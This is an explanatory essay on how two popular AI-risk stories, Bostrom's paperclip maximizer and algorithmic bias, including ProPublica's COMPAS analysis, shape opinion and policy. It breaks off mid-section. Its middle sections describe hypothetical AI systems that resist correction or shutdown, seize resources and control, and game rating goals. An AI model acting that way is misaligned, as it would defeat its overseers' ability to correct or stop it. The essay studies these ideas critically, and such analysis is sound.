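# The paperclip story and the algorithmic-bias story: how popular accounts of AI risk have shaped public opinion and policy

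## What a frame is and how it could change opinion or policy

Two popular accounts of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have had an outsized share of the debate. One is about a machine that destroys humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal. The other is about software that already treats some groups worse than others. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, critics have complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination and other present harms, and people who take the risk of extinction seriously have denied it. Both sides tend to assume that stories about AI change public opinion and that public opinion influences government policy.

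The best-known version of the extinction story is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Someone gives a very capable AI system the goal of making paperclips. The system can make more of them if it has more metal, more energy and nobody able to switch it off, so it pursues all three, and humanity dies out as a result. The cause is *misalignment*, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended, and the system doesn't need to hate anybody for this to happen.

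The unfairness story needs no future machine. A court, an employer or a bank uses software to score people, and the scores go wrong more often, or do more damage, for one group than for another. Many readers know it from the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a program that American courts used to estimate who would reoffend. Researchers call the fault *algorithmic bias*: systematic differences in how an automated system treats or misjudges groups, measured by a stated standard of fairness. (The standard has to be stated, because the same system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.)

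### The four parts of a frame

Communication scholars would call each of these stories a *frame*. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) gave the definition that much later work uses. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them prominent in a text, to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's own example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters identified a civil war as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents, because readers rarely supply a missing cause or remedy themselves.

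Here are the four functions for the *paperclip frame* and the *bias frame*.

| Function | Paperclip frame | Bias frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A capable system pursues a wrong goal until it has destroyed humanity | Automated decisions in use now treat groups of people unfairly |
| Cause | Misalignment; nobody, human or machine, needs to intend harm | Data that record past discrimination, and institutions that build or buy systems without correcting for it |
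| Moral judgement | Recklessness: developers gamble with everyone's lives | Injustice: people who were already worse off bear the errors |
| Remedy | Research on alignment; international limits on development, or a halt | Better data and testing; regulation; refusal to use some systems |

Real texts are messier than the table, though some come close to it. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction, with one by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms. MIRI describes a threat to all of humanity, faults AI laboratories for a lack of seriousness, and asks for a coordinated international response with an "off switch". DAIR describes a threat to marginalised communities, and its remedies include refusing to build a harmful system even when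 it is feasible. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one manifesto-like text per camp, so the contrast is sharper than what ordinary newspaper readers are likely to see.

The accounts in the bias column also disagree about causes. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) applied Entman's four functions to 28 articles, opinion pieces and reports for the public, and compared them with 91 research papers. Of the public texts, 25 blamed systemic bias, meaning the policies and customs of institutions. Of the papers, 55 blamed bias in the training data and 30 named no cause. The remedies differed accordingly, with 78 papers recommending technical improvements to AI and 13 public texts calling for regulation. Two recent pieces on data centres proposed no remedy, but Entman's definition doesn't require a frame to perform all four functions. The public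 sample is small and the researchers gathered it by keyword for one topic, so the counts are better evidence of the range of the bias frame than of its usual form in the press.

### Framing, agenda-setting and persuasion

Researchers use the word "framing" for two different things. *Equivalence framing* puts the same facts in other words. In an experiment that Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. The certain programme was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described this way, but by 22 percent when it was described as leaving 400 people dead. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment with the same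 structure, in which some participants saw an AI model's prediction as an 80 percent probability of success and others saw it as a 20 percent probability of failure.

*Emphasis framing* stresses one side of an issue over another. For example, a politician can talk about what homelessness does to children or about what it costs the emergency services (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). About nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames, according to a review that Brugman co-wrote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested AI messages on 1,063 people, comparing the danger of extinction with nearer problems such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

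The paperclip and bias frames are also emphasis frames, but rather loose ones, because they differ in facts as well as emphasis. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, object to calling this framing. If one group reads about financial risks and another about social consequences, they argue, the experiment measures a difference in content, and "framing" becomes another word for most persuasion. Brugman's entry includes the reply that politicians and journalists rarely just reword things, so a field that studied only rewording would miss most political speech. Even rewording can carry information, since a speaker who mentions the one-third against a policy may be hinting at a view of it.

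The objection matters when judging the influence of the two stories. If people become more fearful after reading that AI might wipe out humanity, they may be reacting to the claim itself, which was new to them. In that case, they would have reacted the same way to a version that didn't mention paperclips or an AI with the wrong goal.

*Persuasion* is the simpler process in which someone encounters a claim, with or without reasons, and comes to accept it. A reader who sees headlines about AI catastrophe and then rates AI as more capable of causing one has changed a factual belief. Framing in the narrower sense changes which considerations a reader applies. In Scheufele and Tewksbury's example, a news story leads people to judge tax policy by its effect on unemployment. Similarly, an article about hiring software could lead readers who had been thinking only about efficiency to judge the software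 by the standards of civil rights law.

*Agenda-setting* is the influence of coverage on which issues people think about, as distinct from what they think of them. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) distinguishes prominent coverage of AI, which makes the technology stand out to audiences, from its portrayal as an opportunity or a threat, which may affect how they evaluate it. If a month of front-page stories led more people to name AI among the country's main problems, without changing anyone's opinion of AI, that would be agenda-setting alone. Scheufele and Tewksbury suggest that exposure can be enough for agenda-setting, whereas a framing effect probably requires some attention to what the story says.

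The classic agenda-setting study, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, examined the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the key issues were, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then coded the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The emphasis of the major news items matched the voters' priorities with a correlation of 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw noted that this correlation did not prove that the coverage had shaped the voters' priorities.

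### From story to policy

The claim that the paperclip story or the bias story changed policy through public opinion involves five steps: someone tells the story, people encounter it, it changes what they believe, it changes how much they care, and policymakers respond. Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and strong evidence for one does not make up for missing evidence for another.

Evidence of how these stories are told comes from *content analysis*, in which people or software code texts systematically to count their themes or frames. The categories need to be fine enough to separate the bias frame from the paperclip frame. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) counts "fairness", "justice", "safety" and "risk" all as keywords of caution, so a total of cautionary stories cannot distinguish the two. Coders also need to separate an article's topic, which is its subject, from its frame, which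 is the perspective from which the writer presents it, because an article can mention bias or extinction only to dismiss it. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) made this distinction in coding 399 articles.

The publication of a story shows that it was available, but an analyst needs other evidence to know whether people encountered it. Sales and audience figures help, and records of what individuals read or watched help more. Researchers can also survey people about whether they have heard of the paperclip maximizer, or of a particular case of algorithmic discrimination, and what they remember of it.

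If a poll finds more worry about AI a year after coverage of its dangers increases, the coverage did not necessarily cause the worry. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that reporting turned towards warning after ChatGPT came out, with more mentions of unspecified "AI risks". The launch could have raised worry separately, because it let people try the technology, or watch a colleague try it, and become uneasy without reading any coverage. Public anxiety can also increase coverage if editors notice what readers want.

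National totals also don't show whether the people who became more worried were the ones who saw the stories. McCombs and Shaw had the same problem, despite their near-perfect correlation, because they compared voters as a group with the media as a group. They could argue that voters in Chapel Hill were unlikely to have influenced national news organisations, but voters and editors may both have been responding to events. Worry could therefore rise after coverage does even if few of the worried people saw the stories and the stories changed nobody's beliefs. Chuan and colleagues say that they assume no causal link between coverage and opinion.

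**Believing.** The best evidence for a change in belief comes from a *survey experiment*, in which researchers show people different material and compare their answers. *Random assignment* means that chance decides who sees what, so the groups differ systematically only in the material. *Preregistration* means recording the hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results, which makes it harder to present a lucky finding as a prediction. *Adjustment for many tests* means requiring stronger evidence for each result when there are many, because some will look impressive by chance.

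In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would not be reacting to differences in style.

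The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, 69 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would still produce three or four "significant" results on average. In the third experiment, extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.31 on a ten-point scale. The P value was 0.04, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur 4% of the time if the headlines had no effect. After adjustment for the number of tests, the P value was 0.25, which is weak evidence. On a five-point scale in the same experiment, the effect on the same belief remained significant after adjustment.

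An experiment of this design doesn't test whether people would come across the story on their own, because the researchers show them the headlines. The control group read nothing, so any difference between it and the headline groups could come partly from people having just thought about AI. Comparing the headline groups with one another helps reduce this problem.

A survey question about extinction also does not, by itself, measure belief in the paperclip frame. An *extinction warning* is any public statement that AI may end humanity, by whatever means. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not specify how AI might cause extinction. Someone could agree with it because AI might help a terrorist engineer a disease or draw nuclear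 powers into a war. Neither fear involves a system with the wrong goal, so a respondent who tells a pollster that AI could wipe out humanity may never have come across the paperclip frame, or may think it silly. A person can also accept that misalignment is a real danger but expect the damage to stop well short of extinction. To measure belief in the paperclip frame, pollsters have to ask respondents how they think the catastrophe would happen.

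*Salience* is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. (Entman uses the word differently, to describe information that is noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience.) Worry is a poor substitute for salience, because people can tell an interviewer that they are very worried about AI, then vote on prices and immigration. McCombs and Shaw's approach was better suited to measuring salience because respondents had to name the issues themselves. Rankings against other issues and evidence of what people do also help. Hoes and Gilardi's outcomes included the importance of other social issues and the signing of a petition, which are both closer to salience than a rating of AI's dangers is.

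The last link is how policymakers respond. The main evidence is *policy attention*, which is the space an issue gets in hearings, bills, laws, official documents, budgets and summits. Dates, the reasons officials gave and the people they consulted also matter. It is hard to judge what a government would have done anyway. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about AI risk can narrow the choices policymakers consider, but their evidence is a close reading of manifestos, which cannot show that any official chose differently. Entman describes a similar narrowing before the 1991 Gulf War, when American news presented the available remedies as war now or sanctions with war later. By his account, negotiation got so little publicity that it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

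A frame can also change policy without changing public opinion. A scientist may persuade a minister over dinner, or an official may read a popular book and act on it while the polls stay flat. Survey experiments on ordinary citizens would not detect either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that Hoes and Gilardi's findings about individuals leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

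## The paperclip maximizer: the argument and what retellings changed

Nick Bostrom gave the paperclip example two sentences in a six-page paper he presented at a conference in the summer of 2003. Most people who know the story learned it from someone else's version, and the versions differ on who chose the goal and whether anyone wanted paperclips at all. Both points affect what causes the danger in the story, and therefore what the remedy would be.

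### Bostrom's 2003 paper

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined *superintelligence* as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first mentioned paperclips in a list of ways in which a superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions, one of which is that its motives might be nothing like a human's. Bostrom wrote that it could have the goal of serving humanity and no desire to rebel, or it could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. He used the example in this passage only to illustrate what is possible, and did not describe anyone building such a machine or dying because of it.

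The other sentence comes near the end, where Bostrom asks whether to speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. One risk is that its creators fail to give it philanthropic goals. They might make it serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The result could be a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom then describes a subtler failure, in which the system creates a world that looks desirable to us now but has lost something essential to human flourishing.

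Between these two passages, Bostrom made points that retellings nearly always leave out. He thought that a superintelligence could help its makers work out what they really meant by a request, which would reduce the danger from clumsy wording. He also advised builders to make friendliness the system's explicit top goal. An agent that judges every option by its present goal will normally refuse to replace that goal, because a replacement would make the present goal less likely to be achieved. This is why the paperclip system resists correction, and why Bostrom expected a friendly system to stay friendly.

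Bostrom ends the paper by arguing that the way to minimise the overall risk is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, and it could then protect humanity from other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism.

### Three premises and the objections to them

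Written out, the argument needs three premises:

1. A system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.
3. A superintelligence would be strong enough to take the resources and keep itself running.

If all of these claims hold, a superintelligence whose goal leaves out human welfare would destroy humanity as a side effect. They don't establish how likely anyone is to build a system with such a goal, and much of the disagreement about the story is about that likelihood.

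Philosophers call the first premise, that intelligence and goals can vary independently, the *orthogonality thesis*. The usual objection is that intelligence includes the ability to reason about ethics, so a mind far more intelligent than ours would realize that making paperclips isn't worth destroying the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, once believed something close to this. In an email exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something was objectively the moral thing to do, superhuman minds would be bound by the same reasoning as everyone else. Bostrom replied that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that he didn't see why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence.

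The main reply to the objection is that a mind can know what is right without being moved to do it. Bostrom's 2003 paper says that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, but that its designers would still choose its motivations. To conclude that paperclips aren't worth making, the system would need some standard of worth other than paperclips. So the objection works only if there are moral truths and grasping them motivates any mind, whatever its makers built it to pursue. Some people believe this, but many sceptics of the paperclip story still accept the weaker claim that a clever machine might not be kind. An economist replying to a summary of the argument on Econlib (2016) complained about its jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

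The second premise is known as *instrumental convergence*. In Econlib's version, a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms that it could use, so it would make fewer paperclips if it left you alive. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the agent's utility as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, so the trillionth paperclip is worth as much to it as the first.

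*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that each additional paperclip benefits the system less, while everyone else has more to gain from stopping it, so a market-like mechanism that weighs these interests would eventually halt production. But if utility is linear, as in Yudkowsky's definition, the benefit of each additional paperclip never falls. A market can also restrain only an agent that is too weak to ignore it, which is the subject of the third premise.

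In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what would happen if the makers asked for only a million paperclips. According to Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Bostrom's answer was that the system could never be completely certain it had reached a million. It might have miscounted, so it would make some more to be safe. If its goal was exactly a million, it could keep improving its ability to count them and use up all available resources. This answer applies only to a system that treats any remaining doubt as worth further resources. A system that needed only 99 percent confidence would have no such reason to continue.

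**Strength.** Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts that a paperclip apocalypse follows from certain assumptions, and asks whether a superintelligence would let those assumptions come true. His model is a "jungle" economy, in which anybody can take everything from anybody weaker. Each human has a strength *s* between 0 and 1 and holds *f(s)* in resources. The AI starts with no strength. It can acquire strength *y* at a cost of *c(y)*, and it can then seize *F(y)*, the total holdings of everyone weaker than *y*. It chooses *y* to maximise what is left for paperclips:

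*F(y) − c(y)*

If *f(s)* is greater than *c′(s)* at every level, each further step in strength brings in more than it costs. The AI then climbs to the top and takes everything. (It also has to pay for each step out of what it has already taken, so its first gains must be free, perhaps because it is good at persuading people.)

Gans then assumes that the AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it needs one that specialises in power. This specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use all available resources to gain more power, so there would be no paperclips. The paperclip AI has the same control problem with the specialist that humans have with the paperclip AI. Being superintelligent, it sees this and leaves the specialist switched off. It would still switch on research AIs, which can't take anything from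 it, and it would get its metal through voluntary trade, which doesn't make humans worse off.

The result depends on the assumption about self-improvement. Gans says that the apocalypse would be possible again if an AI could improve itself while keeping its original goal, and that his paper can't settle whether an AI could do this. Bostrom's 2003 paper suggests one difficulty for Gans, which is that artificial minds are software and easy to copy. A copy with the same paperclip goal would have no conflict of interest with the original, so the original would have less reason to fear it. *AI and the paperclip problem* (Gans, 2018), a version for general readers, ends with the more ordinary worry that a human will deliberately build an AI whose goal is to acquire power, and that it will succeed.

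### Who thought of it first, and what it was supposed to show

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in a post to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who wanted to use technology to extend human life and abilities. He referred to a computational intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of them, but didn't explain the example or present it as new. Bostrom's conference ran from 28 July to 2 August, and his paper was on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky's post came more than four months before the conference and is the earliest known public mention of the example. But authors usually submit conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom may have written his two sentences at about the same time or earlier.

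Bostrom and Yudkowsky could also have discussed the idea privately. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that both belonged to the Extropians and often corresponded. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, once on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and once on friendly AI, but credits nobody for the paperclip idea. Yudkowsky thinks he wrote an even earlier post, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but no such post has turned up publicly.

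An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, first said that Bostrom described the idea in 2003, then that it emerged from conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and finally that Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on the Extropians' mailing list. The surviving documents can't establish who had the idea first. Editors also replaced "paperclip" with "squiggle" in the entry, a change that reflects a more important disagreement about what goes wrong in the story.

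Suppose a company trains an AI system to keep its customers satisfied. If it rewards the system for high ratings, the system may learn to badger people into giving five stars. Researchers call this an *outer alignment* failure, because the company specified the wrong goal. Now suppose the company somehow manages to reward real satisfaction, but the satisfied customers in training all happened to have short phone calls. The system may come to pursue short calls, and later begin hanging up on people. Researchers call this an *inner alignment* failure, because the company specified the right goal but the system learned a different one. More careful specification could prevent the badgering, but not the hanging up.

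Bostrom's sentence about programmers who make a mistake in designing the goal system reads most naturally as outer failure. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* on LessWrong, the discussion site where Yudkowsky has published much of his work, Yudkowsky has since said that he intended an inner failure. The humans gave the AI some other goal, and processes inside it converged on one that looks completely arbitrary to us. In his later telling, the AI came to value tiny molecular shapes that happened to resemble paperclips.

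This is hard to check against the original. Yudkowsky's 2003 post describes ordinary paperclips and leaves out how the AI acquired its goal, and his explanation dates from 2018. Some LessWrong users objected to the new name because the ordinary paperclip story had by then acquired a meaning of its own. They have a point, since the version people heard matters more to the history of public opinion than what Yudkowsky had in mind.

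### What retellings kept and dropped

The story was circulating outside specialist forums before the press took it up widely. Posts listed under LessWrong's entry include one from 2011 about the author of the novel *Robopocalypse* citing the scenario, one from August 2014 about a *Guardian* article, and one from 2016 about *The Economist*.

Bostrom himself made the largest change to the plot. In his 2003 version there was no factory manager, and the paperclips resulted from an error in the goal system. In his 2014 book somebody does want paperclips, at least at first, and an AI designed to manage production in a factory is given the final goal of maximising their manufacture. Journalists who describe a foolish order are therefore following the later version, even when they quote the earlier one. Ough, for instance, describes a powerful AI "tasked with" improving the output of a paperclip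 factory, then quotes the 2003 sentence about transforming the earth.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014), the journalist Angela Chen kept the most important part of the argument. She explained that the danger need not come from evil motives, and that the machine would improve its own algorithm because a smarter machine could get more clips. She blamed the disaster on "bad programming" and on the machine's lack of common sense. The second explanation departs from the 2003 paper, in which a superintelligence outperforms people in general wisdom and social skills as well as in science.

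Later versions portray the machine as more of a servant. Miessler (2015), who heard the idea on a podcast with Bostrom, retells it in *The “Resource Exhaustion” AI Problem*. Someone tells a "toddler AI" that its purpose in life is to make paperclips, and it replies "Yes, master" before connecting to every online system in the world. In The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways than turning us into*, the AI interprets its task literally. Both versions keep the escalation but drop Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence could work out what people really meant.

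The Greek site Gazzetta.gr's *Πώς μια υπερφυής τεχνητή νοημοσύνη, σχεδιασμένη να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες, θα μπορούσε να*, published in September 2026, goes further by quoting Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence with a sentence that is not in the original. According to the added sentence, people must specify the system's goals with complete precision, but Bostrom wrote that a detailed, explicit definition of the goal would not always be necessary. The article does keep his reasons for expecting the AI to get rid of people: they might switch it off, and their bodies contain useful atoms.

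Researchers noticed how vague the story had become. *Back to Square One* (2021), a joke paper about an AI that plays the children's game Chutes and Ladders, cites a "half-remembered advertisement" for Bostrom's book as the source of the idea that all superhuman machines eventually produce limitless paperclips "via some arcane process". It adds that people like to ramble about this at parties. A joke is poor evidence of what most people remember, but this one identifies the part of the story that is easiest to lose, which is why a paperclip goal would lead a machine to seize everything else.

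The game designer Frank Lantz turned that reasoning into a browser game, *Universal Paperclips*, in 2017. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay published by the digital art organisation Rhizome, describes the gameplay. The player first makes paperclips one at a time by clicking a button, then uses the proceeds to buy machines that make them automatically. A program learns to play the stock market, because that pays for machinery faster than selling paperclips does. Later, "HypnoDrones" supposedly advertise the product but actually bring the world under the AI's control. Finally, the player sends self-copying probes into space.

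The game teaches instrumental convergence well. The player acquires money, computing power and control of the human race without malice and without wanting any of them for their own sake. But the game leaves out misalignment. Lantz said that "you play an AI who makes paperclips", so the player is pursuing the goal the game sets, not one that resulted from someone's failed attempt to specify a different goal.

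Some press coverage included the programmers missing from other retellings. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips reveals why AI could be* quotes Bostrom's description of a well-meaning team and his warning to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, and mentions that a benevolent one could bring health and prosperity. But it closes by telling players that they are simulating the end of humanity, and leaves out Bostrom's conclusion that people should build superintelligence as soon as they can do so carefully.

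**The story as satire.** The Rhizome essay calls the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and criticises Bostrom for not discussing the economic system behind the race to build AI. Mark O'Connell, who interviewed Bostrom's circle for a book published in 2017, reads it similarly in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026). In his version, a stationery company gives the order for paperclips. He doesn't believe AI will wipe out humanity. For him, the apocalypse is a metaphor for capitalism, in which companies pursue market dominance and treat human lives as raw material for profit.

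These readings keep the single-minded pursuit of a quantity and the indifference to whoever is in the way, but they change the cause and the remedy. The cause becomes an economic system that serves its owners quite well, so the makers get what they intended. Alignment research would do little about a company whose executives want exactly what it is doing, and O'Connell instead criticises Silicon Valley's lobbying against regulation. Bostrom had explicitly excluded corporations from his definition of superintelligence, arguing that they aren't integrated enough to count as intellects and do many things worse than a single person. That doesn't refute the satire, since a company can do great harm without being superintelligent, but it means that someone who likes the paperclip story as a satire may reject the extinction warning altogether.

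Bostrom's recent views surprised some people because retellings had dropped the end of his 2003 paper. In a 2026 working paper, he argues that developing superintelligence could be worthwhile for people alive today even at a high risk of extinction. The Brazilian business magazine Exame reports the calculation in *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026). Superintelligence that served human interests might reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On that assumption, developing it would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97 percent. (A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, about the remaining life expectancy of a person in early middle age.) Bostrom deliberately leaves the value of future generations out of the calculation, and he doesn't recommend launching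 superintelligence immediately.

Exame presents this as a reversal by the godfather of the pessimists. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* also describes a change of approach, and quotes Bostrom calling himself a "fretful optimist". His emphasis has changed. In 2003 he was mainly concerned with protecting humanity from other catastrophes, whereas the new paper is about how long existing people will live. But he had already recommended building superintelligence in the paper that introduced his paperclips, so the reversal is smaller than it looks to someone who knows only the paperclip story.

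### How well the story explains the danger

The story works best as an explanation of how a machine could do enormous harm without malice. People had learned from films to look for hatred or rebellion, and the goal of making paperclips involves neither. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks "psychopath" would be the wrong word for a paperclip maximizer, just as it would be for a nuclear weapon, because the word implies a departure from human norms that never applied to the system. This point has survived the retellings well. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) opens by saying that an AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy us.

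The popular version is a worse guide to how an AI would acquire the wrong goal. People who hear about a silly order naturally conclude that the solution is to give sensible orders or to word them carefully. The second idea draws support from *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it was supposed to measure when people optimise hard for it. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a LessWrong post, accepts this as a useful lesson of the story. But it notes that in Yudkowsky's version the builders were aiming for something more useful, and paperclips happened to be the goal the AI acquired. According to *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, Yudkowsky regrets his original formulation because it gave rise to the popular version.

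The idea of a literal-minded machine also fits today's language models poorly, since they usually understand what people mean by an ordinary request. *varieties of doom*, another LessWrong post, disputes Bostrom's 2014 book, arguing that AI systems will probably understand our goals before they are superintelligent. A reader replied that Bostrom had allowed for this, since he wrote that the AI may well understand that paperclips everywhere is not what we meant. For Bostrom, the problem was whether it would care. The reader is right about Bostrom, but the timing still matters. If a system understands what people want while it is weak enough to correct, its developers might be able to use that understanding to set its goals, much as Bostrom suggested in 2003.

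Developers of current models can't simply write in an explicit top goal, as Bostrom had hoped the builders of a superintelligence would. They train a large network and adjust it according to how it behaves, so whatever goals it has are a product of training. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this central to his case. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast episode with Soares, describes the concern as "alien drives" that emerge in systems that people have "grown" rather than "crafted". This is much closer to Yudkowsky's squiggles than to the stationery company. It also makes the danger harder to picture, which may be one reason the paperclip story persists.

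Advanced systems might also fail without pursuing any goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tests this possibility by separating two kinds of error. If a model gets a task wrong in the same way every time, its error is *bias*, a statistical term that here does not refer to unfair treatment of groups. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the error is *variance*. The paper measures the share of each model's error that comes from variance. For a paperclip maximizer, that share would be close to zero, because it would make the same mistake every time.

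In all the tasks and leading models measured, failures became less coherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others. These results are evidence against the single-minded maximizer as a description of how present systems fail. They are weaker evidence against it as a forecast, because the measure describes how consistent a model's errors are, not how many it makes or how serious they are. A system could fail incoherently on most of its hard tasks and still consistently pursue a wrong goal on a few.

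In Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), the critic Erik Larson argues more generally that such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. That is too strong for the claim in the first of Bostrom's two sentences, that great intelligence doesn't guarantee humane goals. One coherent example is enough to show this, and anyone who disagrees has to find something incoherent in it. Larson's criticism applies better to people who use the story to judge how likely extinction is. They would need evidence about what goals training produces, and the story provides none.

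## Algorithmic bias: the claim and the cases that made it known

The bias story became known through measurements of software that courts, hospitals and companies were using or testing, so critics can't easily dismiss the danger as imaginary. They argue instead about which differences between groups count as unfair, what causes them, and whether people making the same decisions would do better.

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an early statement of the problem, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people. By this definition, credit software is biased if it gives low ratings to people with ethnic surnames, but not if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills. They described three kinds of bias: bias that already exists in social institutions, bias from technical constraints,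 and bias that emerges only when a system is in use (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

Software that learns from past records can pick up existing bias in several ways. Suppose a lender trains a program to score loan applicants. The records may be skewed because nearly all past customers came from one group, or because loan officers used to turn down good applicants from another. The lender may also have to train the program to predict a poor substitute for what it wants to know. For example, it may have no good record of who repaid and use a record of whom it sued instead. If it was quicker to sue people in some neighbourhoods, the program will learn that pattern.

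The program might also make more errors of one kind for one group, such as rejecting more of the people who would have repaid. A lender can use even an accurate score unfairly. If it knows who is likely to miss a payment, it can offer those customers advice or charge them more.

Unequal error rates can be a symptom of skewed data or a poor proxy, but they can also appear when nobody has made a mistake. This is why the best-known dispute about algorithmic bias was so hard to settle.

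### ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016) described two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had grabbed a child's bicycle while a friend took a scooter. The two items were worth $80. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35 and had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. A computer program rated Borden a high risk for future crime and Prater a low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

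The program was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), sold by a company then called Northpointe. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The questionnaire has 137 items. None of them is about race, but some ask about things that can vary with it, such as whether a parent ever went to prison. (The company, now called equivant, later said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items measure a defendant's needs and don't enter the risk score.)

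Two hand-picked defendants can't show that a program is biased, so the reporters also collected data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to help decide whom to release while awaiting trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations.

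The central comparison covered 7,214 people and counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants. When the reporters counted only high scores, the share of non-reoffenders flagged fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between the two rates grew.

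*Machine Bias* also called COMPAS only somewhat more accurate than a coin flip, because 61 percent of the people it flagged had a new arrest. This comparison slightly understates the program's accuracy, since only 45 percent of the whole sample reoffended and a coin would have been right about 45 percent of the people it flagged. COMPAS did much worse on violent crime, where only 20 percent of its flags were correct.

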